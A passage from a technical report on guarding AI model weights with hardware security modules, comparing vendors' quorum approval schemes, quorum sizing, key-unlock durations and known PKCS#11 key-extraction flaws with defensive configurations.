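Two mistakes can undo the protection. The first is creating the key without a policy, because one can't be added later. Even an empty policy avoids this, since the customer can change it afterwards. The second is leaving a rule empty, because an empty rule imposes no conditions. If the developer writes a strict rule for using the wrapping key but leaves the rule for changing the policy empty, the dishonest employee could rewrite the policy and decrypt the data key with nobody else's approval.

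According to Securosys' *SKA overview*, the module checks approvals for a signature against the key's policy and the specific data to be signed, so an approval for one document does not work for another. If decryption works the same way, three officers who approve unwrapping one model's data key have not approved unwrapping the next model's. The approvals that AWS documents for CloudHSM seem to be broader.

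### Google: a quorum for the instance, not for the keys

Google's Single-tenant Cloud HSM gives a customer an instance, which is a set of isolated partitions on modules in Google's data centers. Quorum members approve changes to the instance, and each has a control key, an RSA-2048 key pair made outside Google Cloud. Google Cloud's *Create and manage a Single-tenant Cloud HSM instance* requires at least three members and at least two approvals. The number of approvals must be smaller than the number of members, and the customer cannot change that number later.

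Google Cloud's *Single-tenant Cloud HSM overview* divides an operation into three stages. First, someone proposes it, which creates an unalterable record of the system's state at that moment. The service then issues data, called challenges, for members to sign with their control keys, and an administrator uploads the signed challenges. Once enough signed challenges are uploaded, someone executes the operation. Google assigns proposing, approving and executing to different roles and recommends dividing the roles among at least two people. Only one proposal can be active at a time.

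Members have to approve the following operations:

- registering the first control keys, which takes signatures from all members;
- adding a member, removing one or replacing a control key;
- refreshing the instance, which the customer must do at least every 730 days;
- disabling, enabling or deleting the instance.

Neither creating nor using a key requires a quorum. Google states that developers can use these keys like any others in its key service, without changing their code. An employee with ordinary permission to decrypt can therefore recover the data key for the weights without anyone else's approval, whatever the size of the quorum.

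Google's quorum instead prevents a single administrator from deleting the instance, which would make every encrypted file unreadable, or adding accomplices to the quorum. If the members suspect a theft, they can also disable the instance, which revokes Google's access to the partitions and stops all of the instance's keys from working. This takes about 15 to 30 minutes after approval, and the thief can still use any data keys they have already unwrapped.

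### Azure: a quorum for recovery

Azure Managed HSM also does not require a quorum for everyday use. Microsoft's *External key management for Azure Managed HSM is now in public preview* describes roles that determine who may perform each cryptographic operation. An account with the right role can decrypt without anyone else's approval. Microsoft's service code sits between the customer and the module and runs in an enclave, a part of a processor's memory that the server's administrator cannot read. The enclave holds the credentials for the module and applies the customer's rules.

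Managed HSM uses shares for the security domain, a file with everything needed to rebuild the customer's partition on new hardware. According to Microsoft's *Key sovereignty, availability, performance, and scalability in Managed HSM*, the file contains the key that establishes ownership of the partition, the partition's credentials, a key that protects data moving between modules, and an initial backup. The customer must download it before the service goes into operation. Microsoft keeps no copy that it can decrypt, so a customer who loses both the file and the modules cannot recover the keys.

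Microsoft asks the customer to create at least three RSA key pairs for this file, send in the public keys and choose a quorum of at most ten. The service encrypts the security domain under a new symmetric key, splits that key with Shamir's scheme and encrypts each share under one of the RSA public keys. Microsoft recommends keeping the private keys offline, on separate devices in separate places, and never giving one person enough of them for a quorum.

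Microsoft's accounts of recovery disagree on where the shares come together. The article on key sovereignty has the customer present the RSA keys to the enclave. Microsoft's *Disaster recovery guide*, which gives the actual commands, describes something else:

1. The customer creates a new managed module and puts it into recovery mode. The module generates an exchange key pair and returns the public half.
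2. On their own computer, the customer runs a command with the old security domain, the exchange key and a quorum of the RSA private keys. The command decrypts the security domain and encrypts it again under the exchange key.
3. The customer uploads the result, which only the new module can decrypt.
4. The customer restores the latest full backup, which contains the keys.

The guide's account is more reliable because it matches Microsoft's reference for the command, *az keyvault security-domain*. The command reads the private keys from files and can run on a computer without a network connection, so the tool on the customer's computer reassembles the secret, not the module. The ownership key and the credentials are briefly in the memory of an ordinary machine, where its administrator could copy them.

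Using an offline computer makes such a theft harder. The upload command can also take the private keys directly, which is shorter, but Microsoft's guide uses the separate offline step to avoid "exposing keys in an online environment". For very sensitive cases, Microsoft suggests storing the private keys in an offline module on the customer's premises. But the documented command needs the keys as files, so a key that can never leave that module would not work with it.

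Microsoft warns that an attacker who obtains the decrypted security domain could set up their own managed module and, with access to the customer's backups, start decrypting the data that the keys protect. The customer would then have to create a new module with a new security domain and re-encrypt everything, because choosing new RSA keys leaves the security domain unchanged.

Someone with the Managed HSM Administrator role can download the security domain again at any time and supply a new set of RSA keys, including keys they made themselves, so they may not need to wait for a disaster or persuade any of the RSA key holders. According to Microsoft's *Full backup and restore and selective key restore*, the same role is also allowed to take a full backup. Together, these permissions seem to let a single administrator rebuild the customer's keys in a module of their own. Administrators can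 also set the access rules, so the simplest way to misuse the wrapping key is to grant themselves permission to decrypt with it.

Microsoft calls the role highly privileged. It recommends alerts for every download of the security domain and the use of PIM, a feature of its identity service that can limit the role to short periods. Unlike the quorum of RSA keys, these measures can expose a dishonest administrator or slow them down.

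### What a single insider would need

The table applies the test to a developer who has asked for a quorum of three wherever the product allows it. The dishonest employee has a valid login, access to the host and one card, PED key or signing key.

| Setup | Can the employee recover a data key alone? | What else would have to fail |
|---|---|---|
| nShield, operator cards, wrapping key not loaded | No | Two other cardholders, or a quorum of administrators if recovery is on |
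| Luna, black PED keys, role not activated | No | Two other holders, or the login check if the stored keys do not also depend on the secret |
| Luna, role activated | Yes, with the application's password | Nothing |
| CloudHSM, wrapping key that may only unwrap | No | Two other approvers, the firmware's check, or control over user accounts |
| CloudHSM, wrapping key that may decrypt | Probably | Nothing, if the usage quorum covers only signing |
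| Securosys, three approvals for use and for policy changes | No | Two other approvers, or the firmware's check |
| Google Single-tenant Cloud HSM | Yes, with ordinary permission to decrypt | Nothing |
| Azure Managed HSM | Yes, with a role that may decrypt | Nothing |

While an nShield key is not loaded, its protection against an employee with one share is mathematical. Even if the employee replaced the module's firmware with a version that ignores every rule, the module could not decrypt the wrapping key, because it would also need information from the other cards.

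A module that counts approvals already contains everything it needs to use the key, and does so once its firmware has verified enough valid signatures. A malicious firmware update could let one person use the key alone, as could an error in that check, in the handling of tokens or in the accounts behind the public keys. Customers who rent a module cannot inspect its firmware, so they have to trust the vendor and the laboratory that tested it.

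The two approaches differ less once three people have inserted their cards. The nShield key is then in the module's memory, and the firmware alone decides who may use it, as in a counting scheme. If a server needs the wrapping key all day, the key is almost always loaded, and combining shares protects it mainly against someone who steals the module or its files. Combining shares is a much better reason to choose nShield if the developer uses the key once a month to release a new model, because the key is then locked most of the time.

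### The case for counting

When a module counts approvals, approvers can agree to a single operation, whereas nShield's cards unlock every key under the same token. Designers choose what each approver's signature covers. Google's members sign challenges tied to a proposal for one operation, and Securosys's approvals cover the data itself. CloudHSM's approvals are less specific, but a user still needs separate tokens for managing keys and for signing with them.

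Signatures also leave evidence, since anyone with the public keys can check later who approved a request if someone has kept the signed file. Google's console lists an instance's proposals, including those that members have approved and carried out. CloudHSM lists a cluster's tokens even to people who have not logged in, so a colleague could notice an unexpected token.

An approval can be withdrawn before it takes effect. Google lets a proposer delete a proposal that already has enough signatures, and CloudHSM gives administrators a command to delete tokens. A Securosys customer can let one person or fraud detection program block a key immediately, while requiring a quorum to unblock it. With smartcards, the three holders can only remove their cards.

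Changing the quorum's members is also easier. When someone leaves a Google quorum, the others approve removing that person's public key, and the old private key can no longer be used to approve requests. A developer with a card set, by contrast, has to collect and destroy the old cards.

These advantages depend on how the approvers store their signing keys. Google's walkthrough uses OpenSSL, a common encryption program, to create the control keys as files, but only for demonstration. The company recommends physical tokens. If three approvers keep their keys as files on laptops, an intruder who infects the laptops can sign for all of them without stealing anything they would notice was gone.

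Approvers also have to know what they are signing. A wrapped data key looks like random bytes, so an approver depends on software to show which model it belongs to. An intruder who controls that software could display the name of a harmless test model next to the data key for the developer's best one. The developer can make this harder by giving each approver a list of the wrapped keys' fingerprints to check on a separate device before signing.

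## How large should the quorum be, and how long does its approval last?

For a wrapping key that protects model weights, 3 of 5 is a reasonable quorum. It is harder to decide how long the approval should last, because a server needs the data key again whenever it restarts, and many restarts happen when no cardholder is around.

### Lockout and collusion

A higher m makes it harder for dishonest holders to use the key, but then fewer missing cards can make the key unusable. Adding cards without raising m gives the developer more spares, but it also increases the number of people a thief could bribe.

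Suppose each card is unavailable 5% of the time, because its holder is ill or traveling or the card is broken. Suppose also that each holder has a 1% chance of being hostile, meaning they are dishonest or a thief controls their card. These events are assumed to be independent, so one holder's absence or dishonesty doesn't change the chance of anyone else's.

A 3-of-5 set locks the developer out when at least three cards are unavailable. Five cards contain ten different groups of three, so the chance that exactly three are missing is 10 × 0.05³ × 0.95², or 0.113%. The chance of four or five missing cards adds 0.003%, for a total of about 0.12%. The same calculation with 1% instead of 5% gives a chance of about 1 in 100,000 that at least three holders are hostile.

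| Quorum | Chance of lockout | Chance of a hostile quorum |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 3 | 0.7% | 3 in 10,000 |
| 3 of 3 | 14% | 1 in 1 million |
| 2 of 5 | 0.003% | 1 in 1,000 |
| 3 of 5 | 0.12% | 1 in 100,000 |
| 4 of 5 | 2.3% | 1 in 20 million |
| 5 of 5 | 23% | 1 in 10 billion |
| 5 of 9 | 0.003% | 1 in 80 million |

Going from a 2-of-3 quorum to 3-of-5 makes lockout about six times less likely and a hostile quorum about thirty times less likely, but it adds two cards to the set and requires one more person at every approval. A 5-of-9 quorum reduces both risks further but requires five people each time. With 5-of-5, nearly one approval attempt in four fails.

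Entrust's *Access Control* recommends a fairly large m and an n of less than twice m, and gives 3/5 and 5/9 as examples. One advantage is that the cards cannot be split into two complete quorums. If a thief took three cards from a 3-of-5 set, the rightful holders would have only two and would discover the theft the next time they tried to use them. With a 3-of-7 set, they would still have four cards and could carry on without noticing.

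Some lockouts are temporary, such as when a cardholder is on a plane. Permanent losses are worse, and they add up if nobody replaces the cards. After one card of a 3-of-5 set is lost, the developer needs three of the remaining four, and the chance of lockout rises from 0.12% to 1.4%. Entrust therefore advises customers to check regularly that all cards are present and working, and to replace lost ones as soon as they notice.

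If recovery is on, the administrator cards need the same calculation. Entrust recommends a recovery threshold above one but below the full administrator quorum. For a 3-of-5 operator set, the recovery threshold should be at least three, since a lower one would make the administrators the easier target. The full quorum then has to be at least four, for instance 4 of 7. Under the same assumptions, the chance that three of seven administrators are hostile is about 3 in 100,000, which is higher than for the operators. With a 5-of-9 administrator set and a recovery threshold of four, the chance of enough hostile administrators to meet the threshold falls to about 1 in 800,000.

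Developers who use signed approvals should also check whether the requester's own signature counts toward the quorum. In AWS's example for its older command-line tool, an operation needs two approvals and the officer who requests it supplies one of them, so only one other person has to approve.

### Why failures come together

Failures are rarely independent, and this matters more than the exact percentages. If all five cards are in one office, and a fire, flood or police cordon closes it 1% of the time, the chance of lockout is at least 1%, about eight times the calculated figure. Cards of the same model can also wear out at the same age, and a flaw in their chip could expose the shares on all of them.

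The risk of collusion is even more sensitive. If three of the five holders report to one manager and will insert their cards when told to, the developer depends on that manager alone. The chance of a hostile quorum then rises from 1 in 100,000 to about 1%, a thousandfold increase. A convincing email that fools one holder may also fool the next two.

In a 3-of-5 set, no office or manager should account for more than two cards, because two hostile holders cannot unlock the key and two absent ones cannot block it. The developer therefore needs to divide the cards among at least three separate groups, for example with two, two and one cards. An nShield module only counts cards, so the developer has to keep to this division when handing them out. Securosys's group quorums can enforce it.

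### The DNS root key: three of seven

The Domain Name System (DNS) translates names such as example.org into network addresses. A signing key at its root lets computers check that the answers are genuine. The Internet Assigned Numbers Authority (IANA) keeps this key in hardware security modules at two sites. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) requires three of seven Crypto Officers to activate a module.

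IANA makes its officers more independent of one another by recruiting outsiders, who must come from separate organizations and may not be affiliated with the bodies that run the root. IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives* lists seven officers for the eastern site, from Australia, Sweden, Czechia, the United States, Zimbabwe, Chile and Sri Lanka, and seven for the western site. Seven more people hold recovery shares, and twelve are in reserve.

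The recovery shares have a higher threshold, 5 of 7. They restore the key that protects the backups, which IANA would need if both modules at a site failed. Under the assumptions used above, 3 of 7 has a 0.0006% chance of lockout and a 3 in 100,000 chance of a hostile quorum. For 5 of 7, the chances are 0.4% and about 1 in 500 million. The higher threshold makes sense for recovery because IANA needs the officers at every routine ceremony but the recovery holders only after a disaster. The officers also have to act inside a guarded facility, whereas the recovery holders keep their own shares and could meet anywhere. Every recovery holder has to prove each year that they still have their share.

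IANA sets the PIN of every officer's card to 11223344 and publishes this in its policy, so the PIN adds no secrecy, but no officer can forget it. The protection comes from the officers' separate safe deposit boxes, the locked facility and the rule that enough officers must stay in the room while the module is active.

Ceremonies are slow to arrange. IANA commits to holding one within 30 days' notice and must have a procedure for when too few officers can come. Since April 2020, early in the COVID-19 pandemic, its policy has also let staff sign further ahead than usual if they have reason to doubt that later ceremonies can take place. They store the extra signatures safely and release them as they fall due.

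A developer cannot prepare for cardholders' absence as safely as an organization that only needs to sign records in advance. A stolen signature can be used only for the record it covers and only until it expires, whereas anyone who steals a data key unwrapped in advance can decrypt the weights, and the key never expires.

### The 2025 IACR election: three of three

The International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR), the main scholarly society for cryptography, elects its officers with an online voting system called Helios. In 2025 it split the key that decrypts the result among three trustees and required all three parts. One trustee lost their part. The association called the loss "an honest but unfortunate human mistake" and said that it could no longer obtain or verify the result (announcement reposted to a mailing list by Gutmann, 2025, *When your security is too secure*).

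heise online's *WTF* reported that the vote was to fill seven positions and had taken a month, which the members now had to repeat. The association could at least hold the election again. A developer whose only copies of the weights depended on a lost key would have to train the model again.

The association had required all three parts of the key so that no two trustees could collude to read individual votes or fix the outcome. If each trustee's part is unavailable 5% of the time, 3 of 3 has a 14% chance of failing. According to *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* (Schneier, 2025), the association chose 2 of 3 for the new vote. That lowers the chance of lockout to 0.7%, but any two trustees can now collude. Clive Robinson, a commenter on Schneier's post, recommended 3 of 5 instead, which would still have protected against two dishonest trustees and allowed for two lost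 parts.

When someone creates a card set in which m equals n, Entrust's graphical tool warns that losing one card will make any nonrecoverable keys unusable, and asks for confirmation.

### How long a key stays unlocked

An nShield approval can outlast the cardholders' visit. Entrust's *Operator Card Sets (OCS)* describes two kinds of set, and the developer has to choose between them when creating the cards:

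- **Standard set.** The keys remain usable only while the last card of the quorum is in the reader. When its holder pulls it out, the module removes the keys from its memory.
- **Persistent set.** The holders can take all their cards away, and the keys remain usable for as long as the program that loaded them stays connected to the module.

Either kind can also have a time-out, specified in seconds, after which the module unloads the keys even if a card is still in the reader. Someone must then remove and reinsert the card before another program can load the set. If staff suspect an intruder, they can remove persistent keys at once by running a command, pressing the module's Clear button or cutting its power. The administrators' authorization has its own time limit, 10 minutes by default.

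Entrust considers a persistent set without a time-out suitable for a web server, but warns that anyone who breaks into the application can use the key. For a root certificate authority, which only rarely signs the certificates that others rely on, it suggests a standard set with a short time-out or none.

A server that runs a model is more like the certificate authority than a web server, which may need its key for every new visitor. The model server needs the wrapping key only once, to unwrap the data key when it loads the weights. The holders could insert their cards, wait a few seconds and leave with them. A standard set with a time-out of about a minute fits this well, and the time-out limits the damage if someone forgets a card in the reader.

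Keeping a standard set loaded on several modules at once is riskier. Entrust's *Operation* explains that the last card inserted has to stay in each module's reader, and that a 3-of-5 set can therefore serve three modules. Four cards are left after the first module is unlocked and three after the second, which is just enough to unlock the third. The three readers then hold a full quorum, probably all in one server room. The same happens with any m-of-n set where n = 2m − 1, such as 5 of 9, if the customer uses it on as many modules as it allows.

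### How long a signed approval lasts

In AWS's older CloudHSM tool, each token works for only one successful operation, after which the user needs a new token and new signatures. The token also becomes invalid if the user logs out or the connection drops, and it does not work in any other program.

The tool displays a validity time for the token, 506 seconds in AWS's example, but AWS notes that the token still works after the counter reaches zero. The validity time is only how long the module is guaranteed to keep the token. An approved token could thus wait in an open session until its owner, or an intruder who has taken over the session, uses it. AWS describes these rules for changes to user accounts, so a developer should test whether tokens for unwrapping keys behave the same way in the newer tool.

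Other vendors' products enforce deadlines. Securosys lets customers set a time-out, the longest allowed interval between the module's timestamp for a request and the submission of the approval, and a time lock, the shortest allowed interval. With a time lock of one day, a colleague who notices an unexpected request has a day to block the key. Thales's CipherTrust key management software discards every approval request after seven days, or after 15 minutes if the requester has not activated it, and a single vote against a request ends it.

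### Servers that restart with nobody there

Suppose a developer runs a model on 200 servers, each of which restarts about once a month. If every restart needs its own approval from a 3-of-5 set, the holders must approve six or seven restarts a day, some of them at night, and insert cards 600 times a month. After a power failure, all 200 servers would need approval at once. Holders who approve requests this often will probably stop checking what each one is for, and could approve an intruder's request, thinking it was another restart.

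The alternative is to let the approval last through restarts. The options differ in how much they automate and in what an intruder on the server can do while no cardholder is present:

| Arrangement | If the server's program restarts | If the module restarts | What the intruder can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard 3-of-5 set, cards removed after use | Three people | Three people | Nothing with the wrapping key until the next approval |
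| Persistent 3-of-5 set | Three people | Three people | Use the key until the program disconnects or the time-out expires |
| Persistent 3-of-5 set, kept loaded by a separate program | Automatic | Three people | Use the key while that program runs, or until the time-out |
| 1-of-n set with automatic reloading | Automatic | Automatic | Use the key while the reloading program runs |
| Key directly under the module key | Automatic | Automatic | Use the key at any time |

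A persistent card set alone does not help much, because the keys disappear when the program that loaded them disconnects, as it does in a crash. Entrust's *Preload Utility* describes a separate program, preload, that loads the card set and keeps its own session with the module open. It writes references to the loaded keys to a file, which other programs on the server read so they can use the keys. The model's software can then crash and restart without any cards. If the whole server restarts, preload stops too, and the three cardholders have to come back.

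The drawback is that the quorum now approves a session, and any program that can join the session can use the wrapping key. According to Entrust's *PKCS#11 library with the preload utility*, programs still ask for a passphrase once preload has loaded a card set, but the library does not check it. The operating system's file permissions are then the main barrier. Entrust advises against preload if users can get around those permissions, an attacker might take over a user's account, or a privileged user is untrustworthy. The last condition applies to a developer that wants a quorum because it fears a dishonest administrator.

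Preload also has a high-availability mode, which checks every 60 seconds by default whether the keys are still loaded and reloads them if a module has restarted. For keys behind operator cards, the mode works only if the set has a quorum of one, all its cards have the same passphrase and one card stays in a reader for each module. The developer has to give up the quorum to get automatic recovery. The mode also makes time-outs unreliable, because after a module restarts, preload can reload an expired key and reset its time and use limits. Someone who can restart the module might do so deliberately to get around those limits.

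The high-availability mode is only slightly stricter than keeping the key directly under the module key. Staff can end access in this mode by removing the card and clearing the module, but neither arrangement requires a second person.

Signed approvals have the same problem. If CloudHSM's tokens for unwrapping also work only once, a key that requires approval for unwrapping needs new signatures after every restart, and the CloudHSM documentation describes no setting comparable to a persistent set. The developer could let servers decrypt without approval, but decryption would then no longer require a quorum.

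Two designs reduce the number of approvals without eliminating them. In one, a small, closely guarded service holds the unlocked wrapping key and gives data keys to the model servers after checking their identity. The quorum then has to approve only when that service restarts, and a second copy on other hardware can keep supplying keys in the meantime. An intruder in the service could unwrap every data key, but the developer has to defend one or two machines instead of 200.

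The other design uses two wrapping keys. The first, guarded by a 3-of-5 standard set, protects all unreleased and archived models. The second, which servers can use automatically, protects only the models in service. When the developer releases a model, three people approve moving its data key from the first wrapping key to the second. An intruder on a production server can probably reach the released models, but the unreleased ones still require the cards. The cardholders have to meet perhaps once a month, which is infrequent enough for them to ask what they are approving.

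## Does the key ever reach the host's memory?

A quorum protects the wrapping key only while no copy exists outside the module, because a copy works without cards or signatures. The key never reaches the host if the module generated it, it is non-extractable, and no sequence of permitted commands can export it indirectly. Default settings can violate the second condition, and a well-known flaw in the usual programming interface makes the third harder to meet than it looks. Some other secrets, most importantly the cardholders' passphrases, reach the host even when the developer sets everything up correctly.

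### Where each secret appears

On an nShield module, the operators' card shares and the rebuilt token exist unencrypted only inside the module. The passphrases are less protected, because a program on the host collects them and passes them on. Many applications reach the module through PKCS#11, the standard programming interface. Its login call expects a single card, so Entrust added its own calls for larger quorums. According to Entrust's *PKCS #11 Reference Guide for nShield Security World v13.9.5* (2026), the program makes one call per card and passes that holder's passphrase each time. In a 3-of-5 login, a single program on the host therefore handles three people's passphrases. The library can also log each call's arguments for debugging, so the developer should check that the log leaves passphrases out.

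Focardi and Luccio (2021) note in *A Formally Verified Configuration for Hardware Security Modules in the Cloud* that PKCS#11 has no defense against a malicious host that intercepts a passphrase. A thief with the passphrase still needs the card and a module of the same Security World, which limits the damage. The passphrase therefore protects a lost card from a stranger, but not from someone who has controlled the host.

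A cardholder in another building uses a reader attached to their own computer. nCipher, which made nShield modules before Entrust, warns in its *Remote Administration Client User Guide* that an ordinary reader does not protect against malicious software on that computer. The recommended reader, the Trusted Verification Device, displays the serial number of the module at the other end, and the holder presses a button to confirm it. The *nShield Trusted Verification Device Installation Guide* lists the device's number keys as "not used", so the holder has to type the passphrase on a computer.

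Entrust's *Remote Administration v13.6.5 User Guide* describes a procedure in which staff manage the module through a remote session, for example over SSH. The cardholders either watch that session or wait for someone to tell them when to insert their cards. A holder who only gets a phone call seems to have no way to enter a passphrase except by telling it to the person at the keyboard, which Entrust tells customers never to do. Thales's Luna modules avoid the problem because holders type their PINs on the PED.

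The table shows where each secret exists unencrypted. A dash means that the quorum does not use such a secret.

| Product | Shares or approvers' keys | Passphrase, PIN or password | Rebuilt token or login secret | Wrapping key | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nShield, card in the module's reader | Module | Host | Module | Module | Entrust |
| nShield, Remote Administration | Card and module | Host, and any computer on which the holder types it | Module | Module | Entrust |
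| Luna with PED | PED keys and PED | PED; after activation, the application's password is on the host | Module (in older designs, the PED) | Module | Thales |
| AWS CloudHSM | Approvers' devices | Host | – | Module | AWS |
| Google Single-tenant Cloud HSM | Members' tokens, or files on their computers | – | – | Module | Google Cloud |
| Azure Managed HSM | Customer's computer, during recovery | Customer's computer, if the recovery key files have passwords | Customer's computer, during recovery | Module | Microsoft |

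The entries for the wrapping key assume that the key meets the three conditions.

### Keys imported from a server

If a server generated the wrapping key and someone later imported it into a module, the key has already been in ordinary memory, and perhaps in a file and its backups. Importing it does not remove those copies.

In an AWS support article on importing keys with OpenSSL, the user puts a temporary AES key into a variable as readable text, then passes it on the command line to OpenSSL, which uses it to encrypt the key for import. On many Linux systems, any user can read the command lines of running programs. Someone who copies the temporary key and the encrypted package can recover the imported key without accessing the module.

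By default, Entrust's PKCS#11 library treats imported keys as insecure, because copies may still exist on the host or elsewhere. It normally stops programs from using an insecure key more than 48 hours after its creation. Customers moving keys from software into a module can override this, but Entrust advises doing so only during the move. These checks catch programmers' mistakes but would not stop an intruder, because the library runs on the host, uses the host's clock, and can be overridden by a setting on the host.

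On CloudHSM, the developer can check a key's attributes, which record its history and permissions. In AWS examples, the attributes "local" and "always-sensitive" are both true for a key that the module generated and both false for an unwrapped key. A false value does not prove that the key was ever in plaintext, because a key that left the module in wrapped form and came back could have the same value. But a wrapping key for weights does not need to leave the module and return, so the developer should replace any wrapping key whose "local" attribute is false.

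Replacing the wrapping key is quick because the module generates a new one and the developer rewraps the data keys under it, without re-encrypting the weights. Rewrapping does not help if a thief already has the old wrapping key and the old wrapped data keys, so in that case the developer also has to encrypt the weights under new data keys.

### Extractable unless told otherwise

In AWS's example of creating an AES key, the new key is extractable, and the listed defaults for Alibaba Cloud's module also make keys extractable. The AWS key is also marked "sensitive", so nobody can read it directly. But the module will release it wrapped (encrypted) under another key, and anyone who knows that other key can decrypt it on a laptop.

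The developer should therefore turn "extractable" off when creating the wrapping key. Under the PKCS#11 standard, nobody can turn it back on afterwards. These are the settings for a wrapping key on CloudHSM:

| Setting | Value for the wrapping key | In AWS's basic example | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| extractable | false | true | Stops the module from exporting the key, even encrypted |
| wrap, unwrap | true | false | The key needs these permissions to protect data keys |
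| encrypt, decrypt | false | false | Either one can expose the keys that it wraps |
| sign, verify | false | true | The key should have no other use |
| derive | false | false | Some ways of deriving one key from another reveal the original |
| Quorum for key management | 3 | 0 | Wrapping, unwrapping and attribute changes then need three approvals |

Turning "extractable" off later is less secure than creating the key with it off. Someone may have exported a wrapped copy before then, and anyone who can unwrap that copy can create an extractable version of the key. The attribute "never-extractable" should therefore also be true. It is false in AWS's example because the key was extractable from the start.

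A non-extractable key also cannot be backed up by wrapping. Focardi and Luccio point out that cloud modules can copy keys among the machines of a cluster through a mechanism outside PKCS#11. AWS also has a command that copies a key to a cloned cluster. The developer can therefore recover from a broken module without making the key extractable, but should test the recovery before encrypting anything important.

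On nShield, the word has a narrower meaning. The module keeps PKCS#11 keys in encrypted files on the host's disk, whether or not they are extractable, and a non-extractable key is one that no program can wrap under a key of its own choice. (Customers can also keep up to 12 keys in the module's permanent memory, but creating them takes the administrator cards.)

According to Entrust's *Attributes*, the library translates a key's attributes into the access control list that the module enforces. Two of them can defeat the quorum:

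- If "private" is false, the module encrypts a secret key under the module key instead of the card set's token. The file then loads without any cards.
- If "sensitive" is false and the Security World is not in Level 3 mode, the list contains permission to export the key in plaintext.

### How permitted commands can reveal a key

PKCS#11, which dates from 1995, has commands both for wrapping keys and for encrypting and decrypting ordinary data. In 2003 the researcher Jolyon Clulow showed that an intruder with access to the interface can combine these commands to extract a protected key. If another key is allowed both to wrap and to decrypt, the intruder can use it to wrap the protected key, then submit the result for decryption as if it were data. The module cannot distinguish a wrapped key from any other ciphertext, so it returns the protected key to the host in plaintext, even though each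 command is legitimate on its own.

Checking existing keys for this combination is not enough, because an intruder with an ordinary account can create a new key with both permissions. Any extractable key that the account may wrap is then at risk. The wrapping key for the weights is safe from this attack if it is non-extractable, but any data key that is extractable while in the module remains exposed.

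Forbidding the combination on new keys does not solve the problem either. Focardi and Luccio describe several ways around such a ban:

- Programs can change a key's permissions, so one could turn off wrapping and then turn on decryption.
- A key that may encrypt and unwrap lets an intruder bring in a key whose value they know and use it to wrap others.
- The permissions belong to a stored copy and not to the key itself. Someone who wraps a key and unwraps it again gets a second copy and can give it different permissions. If one copy wraps and the other decrypts, the attack works again, even with the two copies in different modules.

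The last technique is also an ordinary administrative tool. An AWS support article suggests exporting a key and importing it twice with different permissions, so that one colleague can wrap with it and another can unwrap with it. This requires an extractable key. *PKCS11 wrapping with templates v2*, a proposal to OASIS, the industry consortium that maintains the standard, likewise describes unwrapping as a way to duplicate a key with different attributes.

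Researchers have repeatedly asked for a change to the standard. One proposal was to encrypt a key's attributes together with the key, so that it would return with its old permissions. OASIS had not adopted this when Focardi and Luccio wrote their paper. The newest usage guide at that time, from 2014, still said that a sensitive key "will always remain sensitive". The key does keep that label, but it may not stay secret.

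Entrust's library rejects new keys that combine wrapping or unwrapping with encryption or decryption. The check covers encryption because in some modes, such as counter mode, encrypting and decrypting are the same operation. A host setting turns this check off too, so an intruder could disable it. Entrust's guide describes unwrap-and-decrypt keys as forbidden by default in its passage on this check, but the next passage says that all unwrapping keys may decrypt. A developer can find out whether a particular key may do both by having the module display the key's access control list.

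### Trusted wrapping keys

The standard's own remedy is an attribute called "wrap with trusted", which nobody can turn off once it is on. The module will wrap a key that has this attribute only under a key marked "trusted", and only a special user, the security officer, can apply that mark. An intruder with an ordinary account can still create a key that wraps and decrypts, but cannot use it to export the protected key.

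On CloudHSM, an administrator has the security officer's role. AWS says that by marking a wrapping key as trusted, the administrator certifies that someone has examined it with due care. The "wrap with trusted" attribute is false in AWS's example of a new key, so, as with "extractable", the default is not the safe value.

AWS also recommends giving the trusted key a template, a list of attributes that the module imposes on every key it unwraps. AWS's *How to unwrap a data key with a trusted key* gives the example of making unwrapped keys non-exportable. Such a template would close a gap in CloudHSM's approvals, since the person who runs the unwrap command otherwise chooses the new key's attributes. Focardi and Luccio think templates give a false sense of security, because the key's owner can change attributes after unwrapping. Their objection is fair for a template that only turns off decryption,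 but weaker for one that turns off "extractable", which nobody can turn back on.

Combining templates with approvals may take some testing. AWS offers templates only through PKCS#11 but documents quorum approvals for its command-line tool. On nShield, the module enforces the template, but the template must mark unwrapped keys as unmodifiable. If it marks them as modifiable, the module accepts conflicting values from whoever requests the unwrapping.

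### The configuration that Focardi and Luccio verified

The standard does not say how to create trusted keys or who should look after them. Focardi and Luccio worked this out with three roles. Normal users are the accounts that applications use, and the attacker may control all of them. Key managers create the wrapping keys, and the security officer marks those keys as trusted. The last two roles belong to people or to dedicated management tools, and no production application should have their passwords. Everyone follows five rules:

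1. Every sensitive key is either non-extractable or marked "wrap with trusted" from the moment of its creation.
2. The security officer marks only keys that a key manager created for this purpose.
3. Those keys may wrap and unwrap, and nothing else, for as long as they exist.
4. They are non-extractable.
5. The module generates them. Nobody imports them.

Rule 3 blocks Clulow's attack, rule 4 prevents a second copy of a key with different permissions, and rule 5 excludes wrapping keys whose values the attacker knows. An ordinary application keeps access to every PKCS#11 command, which matters because customers cannot remove commands from rented modules.

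The rules have one drawback. A trusted key cannot leave the module, even wrapped under another trusted key, so the scheme does not allow a hierarchy in which wrapping keys protect other wrapping keys. This hardly affects a developer guarding weights, because envelope encryption of weights needs just one wrapping key above the data keys.

To check the rules, Focardi and Luccio described the interface to Tamarin, a program that tries to prove a security property for every possible sequence of commands. If it finds a sequence that breaks the property, it outputs that sequence as an attack. Their model includes symmetric encryption, wrapping and unwrapping, changes of attributes, and the ownership of keys. They simplified it in two ways:

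- The attacker can freely use any key that permits encryption or decryption, whether or not the module would allow it at that moment.
- The attacker automatically gets every extractable key that lacks "wrap with trusted".

Both simplifications make the attacker stronger than a real one, so a proof against this attacker also covers real attackers. Tamarin proved that the attacker never learns a trusted key, a key created as non-extractable, or a key created with "wrap with trusted". The proof holds for any number of users, keys and sessions, and took about a minute and a half on a 2018 laptop.

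The result assumes that the security officer and key managers follow the rules, that no attacker controls their accounts, and that only a key's owner can change its attributes. CloudHSM meets the last assumption, because a user with whom the owner has shared a key can use it but not change or export it. The other two are harder to meet. Unless password changes require a quorum, a dishonest administrator could take over a key manager's account, create a key that breaks the rules and mark it as trusted. Focardi and Luccio allow one person to be both security officer and key manager, but a developer worried about insiders should give these roles to different people.

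The model also leaves out public-key cryptography and the commands that derive one key from another. Entrust's library restricts several kinds of derivation because they could weaken the original key, and that risk is a good reason to keep "derive" off. The proof doesn't cover mistakes in a module's firmware either.

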